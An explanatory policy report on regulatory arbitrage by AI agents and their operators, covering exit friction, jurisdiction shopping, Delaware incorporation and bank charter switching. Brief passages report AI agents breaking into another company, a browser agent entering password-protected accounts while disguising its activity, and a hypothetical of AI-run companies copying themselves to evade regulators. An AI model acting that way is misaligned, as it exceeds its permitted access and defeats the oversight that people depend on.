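# Should AI agents face friction when moving between oversight regimes?

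## What it means to move an AI agent to another oversight regime

AI agents are AI systems that take actions toward a goal, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, with limited human supervision. Companies now use them for ordinary commercial work, and the law that applies to this work differs between countries. The companies behind an agent can sometimes change which law applies by changing where they incorporate, run their computers or sell. Banks, shipowners and other companies have made similar moves in search of more favourable rules. Some governments let them leave freely, while others impose conditions, charges or lasting duties. It is an open question which of these approaches suits AI agents, and for which moves.

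A software company in country A builds an AI purchasing agent. A firm in country B uses it to order supplies for its customers, all of them restaurants in country D. The agent runs on rented servers in country C. It spends one restaurant's monthly budget on cooking oil that turns out to be unfit for use. Who can do something about it?

The agent's conduct probably falls under the authority of courts or regulators in four countries. The restaurant can sue in D, where it lost its money. Regulators in B supervise the firm, and regulators in A may have rules for companies that build such software. A court in C can order the hosting company to hand over the agent's logs. If the firm moves the agent to servers in country E, the restaurant can still sue in D and the firm still answers to its regulators in B. The move changes only which country's courts can get the logs, which may matter a great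 deal or not at all.

In *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, Pathak describes a harder case, in which a fake video defames a French citizen. An Indian user made the video with a system that was trained in the United States and is hosted on a Chinese platform. Pathak concludes that no country's law governs, because the countries' rules are too different to reconcile. That seems too strong for the cooking oil, where several countries have an obvious claim to apply their law, but it is still possible for four sets of rules to apply on paper while no court can collect the money.

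The developer is the organisation that builds the model or agent (the company in A), and the deployer is the person or organisation that uses the agent to act on its behalf (the firm in B). Real supply chains can be longer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system built on it, so "the developer" may be two companies in two countries. An oversight regime is the set of rules, supervisors and remedies that applies to an agent and to those responsible for it. A mover leaves its home regime and enters a receiving regime.

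### Four ways to move

If the firm in B dislikes its regime, it has roughly four options. People often lump them together, though they change quite different things.

A company can change its legal seat largely through paperwork. *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, in Inference Magazine, recounts how Tesla and SpaceX left Delaware and reincorporated in Texas. A new seat changes the company law that governs disputes between directors and shareholders, and sometimes the tax bill, but it does little about the restaurant in D. A company can get a related effect by changing which of its offices is responsible for the customer. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, describes how Facebook rewrote its terms before a strict European privacy law took effect, so that its American headquarters rather than its Irish office would handle the data of 1.5 billion users, who stayed where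 they were.

A developer can also move its staff and technology. The home regime then loses the engineers its officials could question and the means of altering the agent. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move in this way rather than give up the work. Such a move is slow and expensive because staff have homes, and managers and investors want to be in particular places. Inference Magazine expects AI to loosen these ties, because labour done by software can "hop between datacentres". This forecast matters most for firms with few human staff, and there may never be many of them.

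An agent can move the computers it runs on, which is the easiest option but, taken alone, perhaps the weakest. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how Google tried to escape an Illinois law on biometric data by arguing that the conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, focusing instead on the photographs, which Illinois residents had taken and uploaded through an Illinois internet address.

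It is also unclear what counts as moving when the agent is software. *How to Count AIs* points out, in a discussion of liability, that AIs can copy, split and merge at will. If the firm starts a copy in E and leaves the original running in C, has the agent moved? What if each handles half the orders? It is probably more sensible to ask who runs the agent and where its purchases land than to ask where the agent is.

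Finally, the firm can withdraw from a market or enter one. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses "regulatory flight" to describe organisations choosing not to develop technology in regions with stricter rules. If the firm withdraws from D, the restaurants there lose the agent, along with its risks and uses, whereas if it only moves its seat, staff or servers, they still deal with the same agent under different supervision. A firm that starts serving D takes on D's rules, and under some laws, including the EU AI Act, this applies wherever the firm has its seat.

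An agent can also move between private oversight regimes without crossing a border. Suppose the agent buys through an online marketplace that restricts automated shoppers, and the firm switches it to a rival marketplace that welcomes them. The countries stay the same, but the agent now works under different rules, enforced by a different company. Breaking such rules can lead to a lawsuit. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, describes an early case in which a large marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent, alleging that the agent had entered password-protected areas through customers' accounts and disguised what it was doing. Changing platforms does not release anyone from public law, though, so the restaurant can still sue in D.

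### Real moves, paper moves and lies

Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the activity stays much the same. Writers have also used the term much more broadly. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on its scope and traces it to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation. Murray also complains that stretching the term to cover all legal avoidance makes every regulation look futile. Pollman takes a narrow example from the tax scholar Victor Fleischer, in which a company that would do best to incorporate in Delaware picks Bermuda to pay less tax on the same business.

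Regime shopping is arbitrage in which the mover gets a lighter rule by choosing a different regime. Arbitrage can also happen within one regime, as when the firm in B moves nothing but relabels its agent so that it falls into a more lightly regulated category.

Much of this is lawful, and some changes of regime are not arbitrage. If the firm closes its office in B, hires people in E, answers to E's supervisor and honours its contracts with the restaurants, it has made an ordinary business decision, possibly because electricity is cheaper in E.

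Other arrangements follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and Yew and colleagues apply it to AI. In a version of one of their examples, the agent chooses every supplier, but a clerk in E approves the choices and sends the orders to D. The firm can then argue that D received a human decision and no AI output. If the clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, the restaurants are no safer than before. Yew and colleagues are mostly predicting, since they found little documented avoision under the EU's Act when they wrote. Legislators have long used what Fleischer calls "antiplanning rules" against such schemes, such as tests of economic substance, under which a court looks past the form of a transaction.

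Fraud requires deception. If the firm tells its regulator in B that it has shut the agent down, but keeps it running from E, it has lied, whatever the merits of regulatory competition. Software can help with this kind of concealment. Uber's "Greyball" tool, which Pollman describes, identified officials posing as riders to gather evidence and showed them a fake version of the app. London's transport authority cited the tool when it refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017.

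These distinctions matter because friction on leaving mainly affects companies that move openly. It does little against companies that lie, since they won't declare that they are leaving.

### Who does the choosing

Strictly speaking, the purchasing agent does not choose any of this, because it generally has no legal standing to do so. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems lack legal personality and so cannot give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility in their own right. The technical label "agent" does not make the software an agent in the legal sense. Several American states, beginning with Idaho in 2022, have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Proposals in Delaware and Argentina go in the other direction,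 though Argentina's bill would still require a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*.

So people and companies decide whether to move an agent, and they bear the blame if the move goes badly. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports British regulators' view that an organisation remains responsible for obeying the law when it uses an autonomous system. In California, a statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own.

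This works as long as somebody can find the people. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) presents a paper in which Seán Boddy and co-authors worry about agents whose principal (the person they act for) is hidden, or who have no principal at all. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a detailed scenario along these lines by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre. Thousands of companies run by software register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When regulators go after one of them, the group moves its assets to sister companies and sets up new ones. Nobody has documented such a group, and Hoel and Aguirre are arguing for a ban on companies without a responsible human. They also concede that they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, which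 is by far the hardest part.

### Should leaving be free?

One view is that firms should be able to move their agents freely, because the possibility of exit keeps regulators accountable. Suppose a regulator takes two years to approve a routine update, or writes its rules to please the firm's local competitors. An election may not fix that, but a few firms leaving might, because the jurisdiction would lose jobs and tax revenue and someone in its government would ask why. Pollman allows that arbitrage can sometimes soften rules that special interests have shaped, or alert legislators that the law treats similar companies differently. The threat of leaving is often enough. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), a technology executive and Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that unless the United States offers agents a careful legal form, the activity "will migrate offshore". Both have a stake in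 the answer. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that one of them would run the scheme and the other founded the company building it. More generally, exit is hard to interpret as a signal, because a company escaping a bad rule looks the same from the outside as one escaping a good but expensive rule.

The opposite view starts with the restaurants in D, which have no say in where the firm goes. If the firm picks a weak supervisor, it keeps the savings while its customers bear much of the risk. Its competitors then feel pressure to follow. Marwala warns in an article for the United Nations University that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage. This could happen even within a single legal system. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the prospect that developers will favour the national testing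 schemes that seem least strict. Companies may say they only want "regulatory clarity", but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls that phrase "often a euphemism for minimal oversight".

Pollman doubts that a company can usually pick one law and leave the rest. Laws come bundled with one another and with investors, skilled workers and the personal preferences of executives, so a firm that wants E's light AI rules has to take E's courts and labour market as well. The more easily an agent's owner can separate the rules it wants from the rest of the bundle, the stronger the case against free exit. But restricting exit has drawbacks too. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies will have to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which each country's rules stand alone.

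### Kinds of friction

The term "friction" is borrowed from tax law. *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (Schizer, 2001) examines why some narrow tax reforms stop the transactions they target while others only lead taxpayers to adjust the deal and carry on. Schizer found that the difference often lies in transaction costs, accounting rules and other obstacles outside the tax law. This report uses the word more broadly, to mean any cost, delay or condition attached to a change of regime, including those that governments create on purpose. The opposite of friction is recognition, in which one regime makes the move easier by accepting another's checks in place of its own.

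| Friction | How it works | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exit condition | The mover must settle something before it leaves | The firm resolves an open investigation in B before it transfers its seat |
| Exit charge | Leaving triggers a payment | The firm pays B when it moves its business to E |
| Continuing duty | An obligation under the home regime outlasts the departure | The firm keeps the agent's old logs available to B's regulator |
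| Market-access rule | Rules apply where customers use the agent's output | D applies its rules to any agent that buys for restaurants there |
| Persistent identifier | A number or credential, with its record, stays with the agent | E's regulator can look up the cooking-oil incident |
| Ban or forced move | A government forbids a move or orders one | A forbids the developer to transfer the model abroad |

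## Why developers move and how governments respond

Suppose the firm that runs the purchasing agent opens an office in country D, near its restaurant customers, and runs the agent from there. D then requires every company that runs an agent on its territory to have a person approve each order. The firm can hire people to approve the orders, stop serving D, or look for a country from which it can keep serving the restaurants without hiring anyone. Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold treat such situations as a three-step game, which helps to explain why firms sometimes stay even when leaving costs very little.

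### A game in three steps

A government that decides to regulate a technology usually starts with conduct inside its own borders. It has police, agencies and staff there, so it can easily find violations, and a local rule works well enough for most conduct.

In the second step, companies choose whether to comply, withdraw from the market or "evade", which Lancieri defines as moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first country. Evasion in this sense is roughly regime shopping and need not be unlawful. How difficult it is depends on the product. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad still has to bring the cars in through a port, where officials can seize them, while a digital service can reach customers without passing through one.

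A company may need to move only the legally risky step of its work to a friendlier country, as Google Books shows. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in American copyright law. European copyright law is territorial, so it did not apply to the scanning, although Europeans could use the finished service. AI developers may be able to do the same with training. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri considers it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU.

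In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its reach. The United States extended its reach in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, under which American companies must comply with warrants for data wherever it is stored. Congress passed the Act after a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. A government can also write rules that cover conduct abroad if it has effects at home, as competition law does with foreign cartels.

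The game can end in four ways. D may decide not to regulate, because the harm looks small or because policing would cost more than it is worth. Firms may comply. Some may comply while others serve D from abroad, which D tolerates because it cannot catch them all. Or firms may leave the market.

Firms can also look ahead. If the firm expects D to extend its rule as soon as it moves, moving would save it money for only a few months, and it may as well hire the clerks now. Lancieri gives this as part of the reason evasion seems to be "relatively rare". Such foresight also makes the evidence hard to interpret. If few firms move, that may be because they don't much mind the rules, or because they expect governments to extend the rules to cover them after they move. In the second case, if a government saw few departures and became less willing to extend its rules, more firms would soon leave.

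### When the receiving regime shares the gains

The government of country E, which has the lighter rules, may want the firm's jobs and taxes. The firm saves money by moving there, and some of the saving reaches E as salaries and tax revenue. E then has a reason to keep its rules light or loosen them further, while most of the harm falls on restaurants in D. Lancieri counts this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Capture makes moves more likely because companies can help create a lenient regime instead of waiting for one to appear.

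Lancieri's example is Ireland, which offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation within the EU and bore little of the resulting harm. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. In a shorter account for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold go further, saying that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's privacy law. That is too strong, since the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. But its draft decision had contained no fine, and a board of European regulators ordered it to impose one. Capture may therefore have made the regulator reluctant, and the board partly made up for that. Most countries outside the EU have no such body above their own regulators.

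A regulator can also go soft without any help from companies. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled three populations: users who either trust an AI product or avoid it, developers who build safely or cut corners, and regulators who enforce the rules or don't bother. Members of each population tend to copy whoever is doing better. A regulator receives funding whenever users adopt the product, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcing costs it an amount *c*, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further *v*. If *x* is the share of users who trust the product and *y* the share of developers who build safely, then switching from laxity to enforcement changes the regulator's payoff by

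−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

This is always negative, so regulators tend to become lax however severely developers are punished. Alalawi and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, which helps if the product is not too risky for users. In the other, users can see a regulator's record and refuse products supervised by a lax one, which then loses its funding. If all users do this and developers build safely, regulators gain by enforcing the rules as long as the funding exceeds *c*.

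Nobody in the model can change regimes, so it does not directly cover arbitrage. But a country that depends on fees from newly arrived AI firms would be in much the same position as the model's regulator. The second remedy would then require the restaurants in D to know which country supervises their purchasing agent and how well. Most restaurant owners would not know this, and it would be odd to expect them to find out.

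Lancieri argues that some governments don't extend their rules to foreign firms because it gets expensive when every government does. If B, D and E all apply their rules to the same agent, the firm must learn three sets of rules, which may conflict, and it may have to run three versions of the agent. At some point it may drop the smallest market.

Lancieri sees four possible global outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, as they do in consumer protection. They may agree on common rules, as competition authorities began to do once conflicting merger reviews became costly. One large market may set the rule for everyone because companies prefer to make a single product, as when Apple put USB-C ports in iPhones worldwide after the EU required them. Or each country may insist on its own rules regardless of the consequences. Because governments now see AI as a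 matter of national security, Lancieri expects mostly this last outcome, with occasional cooperation among countries with similar interests.

### Towns, burgers and offshore finance

Whether this is bad depends on how competition between regimes changes the rules. The standard argument for such competition goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model of American towns. Each town offers a package of taxes and services, and households move to the town that suits them. By moving, they reveal what they are willing to pay for, which they might otherwise have reason to hide. A town that offers poor value loses residents. Applied to companies choosing between sets of rules, the same reasoning supports letting companies move freely between regimes.

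Tiebout was open about how much his model assumes. It assumes that households move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and do not depend on a local job. It also assumes that no town's services help or harm people in neighboring towns. The case of the purchasing agent clearly violates this last assumption, since the firm picks E and the restaurants in D get the bad oil.

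Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* applies the argument for competition to AI with little concern for such spillovers. It compares governments to burger chains, which serve people better when there is a rival across the street. But diners choose only their own meal, while a developer's choice of government can also affect other people. The article recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups, a term from ship registration. It mostly cites their low taxes and quick incorporation, which have little to do with AI oversight. Estonia belongs to the EU, so a start-up that moved there would come under the AI Act. The article names no AI company that has moved to any of the four countries.

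Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects a race to the bottom, in which governments keep loosening their rules to avoid losing business to one another, and draws a comparison with offshore finance. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false stories, which the firm's home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, buys data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. An investigator would need help from several governments, some of which earn money from the arrangement. Money launderers have worked this way for decades, and governments have had only modest success against them.

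The comparison suits some agents better than others. A launderer wants nobody to notice the money, but the purchasing agent has to deal openly with restaurants, suppliers and banks in D, and D can regulate any of them. The false stories are closer to laundered money, because their author never needs to appear. Nussbaum also concedes that in 2023 large companies with a lot to lose owned the most capable systems. The argument relies on models becoming smaller and cheaper, which they have, but it is still a forecast, and the firm with the Bermuda holding company is hypothetical.

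### What Delaware can and cannot settle

American company law has provided the longest test of these ideas. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and Delaware has long been the most popular choice. According to Inference Magazine, Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from franchise taxes on companies. This gives the state a strong incentive to please whoever decides where to incorporate.

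William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that this meant pleasing managers at the expense of shareholders, and called it a race for the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with poor legal protections. Managers who chose a state with such laws would then struggle to raise money and be more likely to lose their jobs in a takeover, so the competition between states would be a race to the top.

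Later studies have not settled the question. Roberta Romano found in 1985 that share prices tended to rise around the time companies changed their state of incorporation, which fits Winter's view. Robert Daines reported in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth more than similar companies elsewhere in the 1980s and early 1990s. But Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage held only for smaller companies and vanished after 1996. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2003 that states with more laws against hostile takeovers, which protect managers, were better at keeping companies. These findings seem to fit a modest benefit to shareholders at some times and perhaps none at others.

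Even clear evidence in Delaware's favor would not carry over to AI agents. Winter's argument works because the investors hurt by bad company law also set the share price. The restaurants in D own no shares in the firm. If a move lets the firm save money at their expense, its share price should go up, and the move would look like a success in a study of share prices.

In 2022 Delaware removed some of the friction for companies leaving the state. Until then, a Delaware company needed the consent of every shareholder to convert directly into a company of another state, and since then a majority has been enough. Inference Magazine links the change to the moves of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas and of Dropbox and Pershing Square Capital to Nevada, and notes reports that Meta was considering Texas. The article calls the change a "ruling", but Delaware's legislature made it. Even under the old rule,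 a company could leave with only a majority vote by merging into a shell company in another state. Tesla also had a more obvious motive, since a Delaware judge had struck down Elon Musk's pay package a few months before its shareholders voted to leave.

In March 2025, after several of these departures, Delaware's legislature made it easier for controlling shareholders to defend their deals in court and narrowed the company records that other shareholders can demand. Someone on Winter's side could call this a state correcting its mistakes under pressure, while Cary would have called it the race for the bottom. The two sides disagree only about whether the old rules were good.

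### Threats and actual moves

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI developers have moved because of rules. Lancieri calls evasion rare but gives no figure. The available evidence is a collection of individual cases, most of which are threats, delays or moves of something smaller than a company.

OpenAI has made two of the best-known threats to leave. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, chief executive Sam Altman said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* also quotes him as saying he had heard the draft would "get pulled back". The threat looks like a short-lived negotiating position.

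The second threat concerned California, whose attorney general was reviewing OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving the state, an option described as "last-ditch" (SFist, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that a spokesperson denied any concrete plans. Seven weeks later the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a revised plan. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's concessions included a commitment to stay in California.

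In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters in the state, but only subject to its directors' legal duties to the organisation and its mission. It must give at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to move the headquarters out of state. The attorney general cannot veto the move but can hire experts to review it at OpenAI's expense. These terms still add friction to the departure of a leading AI developer, and California obtained them because OpenAI needed something from the state at the time. A government that waits until a company has decided to leave will rarely have as much leverage.

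About a year later, California sued OpenAI over an incident in which its agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take the profits from practices the state considers risky. In response, a company spokesperson promised to keep engaging with the attorney general's office. Moving OpenAI's headquarters would do little about a lawsuit over past conduct.

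Companies have more often withheld products from a market or left it than engaged in regime shopping. Lancieri notes that Apple and Meta declined to release some of their latest models in Europe, and that Meta blamed unpredictable regulation. Google and Meta had earlier left China because they did not want to meet some of its requirements. Nussbaum mentions that OpenAI briefly cut off ChatGPT in Italy over a regulatory question.

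Whole companies do relocate. Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved from China to Singapore, and the Chinese government's response is discussed later. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) describes a move out of the US, which many people regard as the natural home for AI companies. That move is hard to explain if AI companies simply go wherever the rules are lightest. Its cost also suggests that even changing a company's legal seat, supposedly a matter of paperwork, can involve heavy friction.

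### Warnings about arbitrage

Companies also warn of arbitrage in general terms. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) complained that individual American states were creating "regulatory arbitrage" with their own AI laws, to China's benefit. It argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American developers than against Chinese ones, so the Americans carry a burden that their rivals escape without any developer moving. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI made a similar point about Chinese companies and added that the state could fall behind other states or even countries if it regulated AI as clumsily as it had regulated building.

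*Mutually Assured Deregulation* presents the White House submission as a warning that AI development will flow to places with minimal oversight, which goes further than the passage does. But the article also quotes OpenAI telling the British government that companies decide where to train models partly on "regulatory clarity" and "ease of compliance", which is much closer to a warning that developers will move. It also cites a Tech Nation survey in which 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. However, founders who are considering a move may not make one, and the survey evidence focused on shortages of talent and of capital for growing companies.

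The article mainly argues against the belief that safety rules slow developers enough to matter. Its most useful point is about China, where companies have had to pass security assessments before offering generative AI to the public since 2023. Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for clearance. If China has burdensome rules of its own, it gains less from American rules than OpenAI suggests. The article also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. A European founder who moves to California may well be doing so for these reasons.

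Some of the article's other evidence is weaker. It reports that companies which completed testing under the British financial regulator's supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator chose which companies to admit, so they may have been more attractive to investors from the start. The article also concedes that bad rules can be a serious burden, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

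It has also become harder to say which regimes are lenient. In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues thought that President Trump's order removing earlier AI safeguards might serve as an invitation to shift operations to the United States. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, AI executives who had supported deregulation were calling Trump's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything his predecessor had proposed. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) describes an Austrian effort to attract leading AI laboratories to the EU by promoting its legal stability. A lenient government can change its policy before a company finishes moving there, so companies that take this risk seriously may prefer strict but stable rules.

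### Do agents make firms more mobile?

If AI loosens firms' ties to a place, as Inference Magazine expects, their past behaviour will be a poor guide to their future moves. The article gives the example of scientific laboratories, which today need to be near highly trained people. If AI systems come to design experiments, interpret results and talk less experienced workers through each procedure over a headset, a laboratory can go almost anywhere that has the equipment. The article expects habit and specialised equipment to slow this shift, but considers the direction clear.

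The article partly acknowledges a problem with its argument when it expects companies to choose locations by the supply of computing power and the price of electricity as well as by the rules. Data centres and power stations are much harder to move than people, so AI may make a company less tied to its staff but more tied to a power supply. Toma asks whether Europe's legal stability can make up for its lack of American computing power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Anthropic told the White House that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the country failed to meet their energy needs.

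The two ties don't bind everyone equally. A developer that trains the largest models needs enormous data centres, which few countries can offer. The firm with the purchasing agent needs only some rented servers, which it can get nearly anywhere. Mobility should therefore increase most among small deployers, which also have the least reputation to lose and attract the least attention from regulators. We can learn little about them from evidence about OpenAI's headquarters.

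### A worked example

The right amount of friction depends on who is moving, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 firms would like to move from B to E. Forty are regime shoppers. Each gains $10 million by moving and costs other people $30 million, a net loss of $20 million. The other sixty want cheaper electricity or a better airport, and each gains $6 million at nobody's expense. B can impose a charge on leaving. Because the charge is a transfer from the firm to B's treasury, it affects the overall total only by changing who moves.

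| Policy | Who moves | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Free exit | All 100 firms | −$440m |
| $8m charge on everyone | The 40 shoppers | −$800m |
| $12m charge on everyone | Nobody | $0 |
| $12m charge on shoppers only | The 60 harmless firms | +$360m |

With free exit, the shoppers' moves cost a net $800 million and the harmless moves bring in $360 million. The second row shows that a moderate charge on everyone is worse than no charge, because it stops the firms with the smaller private gain, which here are the harmless ones. The shoppers pay the $8 million charge and move anyway. If the friction is delay and paperwork instead, nobody receives the $8 million, and the total falls to −$1,120 million.

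This result depends on the shoppers having more to gain. If the private gains were reversed, at $10 million for each harmless firm and $6 million for each shopper, the same $8 million charge would stop all the shoppers and none of the harmless firms, and would yield $600 million. It is not obvious which pattern is more common. A firm that moves to escape an expensive rule probably gains more than one that moves for a better airport, but a firm that moves to be near its largest customer may gain more than either.

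The result also depends on how much harm each shopper does. A charge that stops everyone is better than free exit if that harm is $30 million, but worse if it is below $19 million, because the harmless firms' gains would then outweigh the damage. Nobody has measured this harm for AI agents, and people who disagree about free exit are often assuming different amounts without stating them.

The last row of the table looks attractive, but it assumes that B can tell the two groups apart. Suppose that B wrongly charges a share *e* of the harmless firms, which then stay, and misses a share *d* of the shoppers, which then leave without paying. The total in millions of dollars is

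360(1 − *e*) − 800*d*

If B misjudges one firm in ten in each group, the total is still $244 million. If it misjudges 31% in each group, the benefit is gone, and B would do just as well to charge every firm $12 million. If it decides by coin toss, the total is −$220 million, which is still better than free exit.

Each missed shopper costs $20 million and each harmless firm that B wrongly holds back costs $6 million, so on these numbers B should accept holding back up to three harmless firms to catch one more shopper. Real shoppers would be harder to identify because they would claim to want cheap electricity. B would need a sign of a firm's motives that is hard to fake, and American bank supervisors have spent years looking for one in banks that ask to change supervisors.

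## Conditions on leaving: what bank supervision shows

Since 2010, American law has generally barred a bank under an enforcement order from changing supervisors until it has dealt with the problem that led to the order. This is an exit condition, and economists have studied in some detail the switches banks made before it took effect.

### How a bank chooses its supervisor

A commercial bank needs a charter to open, either from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, or from a state banking department. The OCC supervises the banks it charters, which are called national banks. For a state bank, the state's department shares supervision with the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. The FDIC insures deposits at all these banks, so it bears the loss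 when one fails, whoever supervised it.

A bank that wants to switch supervisors applies to the one it hopes to join and does not need the consent of the one it is leaving. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 changes of federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, about a third of them around the time of a merger. Roughly one bank in ten switched at least once. Approval typically took 15 to 30 days. Managers usually said they wanted additional powers, lower compliance costs or an easier way to expand across the country.

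The supervisors have money at stake too. The OCC gets almost all its funding from fees on national banks, and most state departments also charge fees, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC examine state banks for free. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende 2014) gives fee schedules under which a bank with $100 million in assets would have owed about $49,000 to the OCC in 2012, or about $29,000 to California. Large banks matter far more to a supervisor's budget. The OCC lost 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter after a merger in 1995, and New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue when Chase's successor went back to a national charter in 2004.

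### Colonial Bank

Colonial Bank, of Montgomery, Alabama, switched federal supervisors three times in eleven years. As a state bank, it moved from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve in 1997. It became a national bank under the OCC in 2003, then returned to a state charter in 2008, under Alabama and the FDIC. Supervisors rate banks from 1 (no concern) to 5 (in need of immediate attention), and the OCC gave Colonial a 2 in 2007. By 2008, OCC examiners had found enough to seek a worse rating. According to Rezende, the OCC believed Colonial left because of those findings.

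Alabama closed the bank in August 2009, when it had about $25 billion in assets. The FDIC first estimated the loss at $2.8 billion, according to HousingWire. Eight months later, the journalist Colin Barr reported in *Colonial failure gets more expensive* (2010) that the estimate had risen to $3.8 billion.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Colonial Bank, Montgomery, Alabama* (2010) reports that the OCC, the FDIC and Alabama's banking department had each expressed concern about Colonial's risk management. It attributes the failure to heavy lending for property development, investments in risky mortgage securities, weak loan underwriting and an alleged fraud in the mortgage business. Colonial might well have failed even if it had stayed with the OCC. If it gained anything by leaving, it was probably time, since a new supervisor needs to form its own view before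 it acts.

Silverton Bank gained time in this way. It left the Federal Reserve for a national charter in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had found significant weaknesses before the OCC admitted it. The OCC did not fully examine the bank until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last full examination, though the limit was 12 months. It then gave Silverton a 5, and the bank failed the next year. Vineyard Bank took a national charter in 2006 and also failed in 2009. An OCC official told auditors that OCC examiners had given Vineyard a 2 without knowing about some of the steps its earlier supervisors had taken to deal with its problems.

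### Do banks get better ratings by switching?

These three banks failed, but most banks that switch do not. Rezende studied the wider pattern, using examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. The crucial boundary is between ratings of 2 and 3, because a bank rated 3 gets more frequent examinations, often pays higher fees and is more likely to face corrective action.

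Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter improved their rating at the next examination, compared with roughly two thirds of those that had switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter improved, compared with about half of those that had switched to a national one. These gaps are large, but the sample contains only 288 examinations of banks that had just moved to a state charter and 98 of banks that had just moved to a national one. Most of those banks had good ratings before they moved, so the figure for state banks that switched may be based on very few banks.

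There are also innocent explanations. Supervisors presumably turn away applicants that worry them, so the banks that manage to switch may be healthier than their old ratings suggest. Or each bank may move to whichever supervisor thinks better of its business, even if no supervisor favours newcomers.

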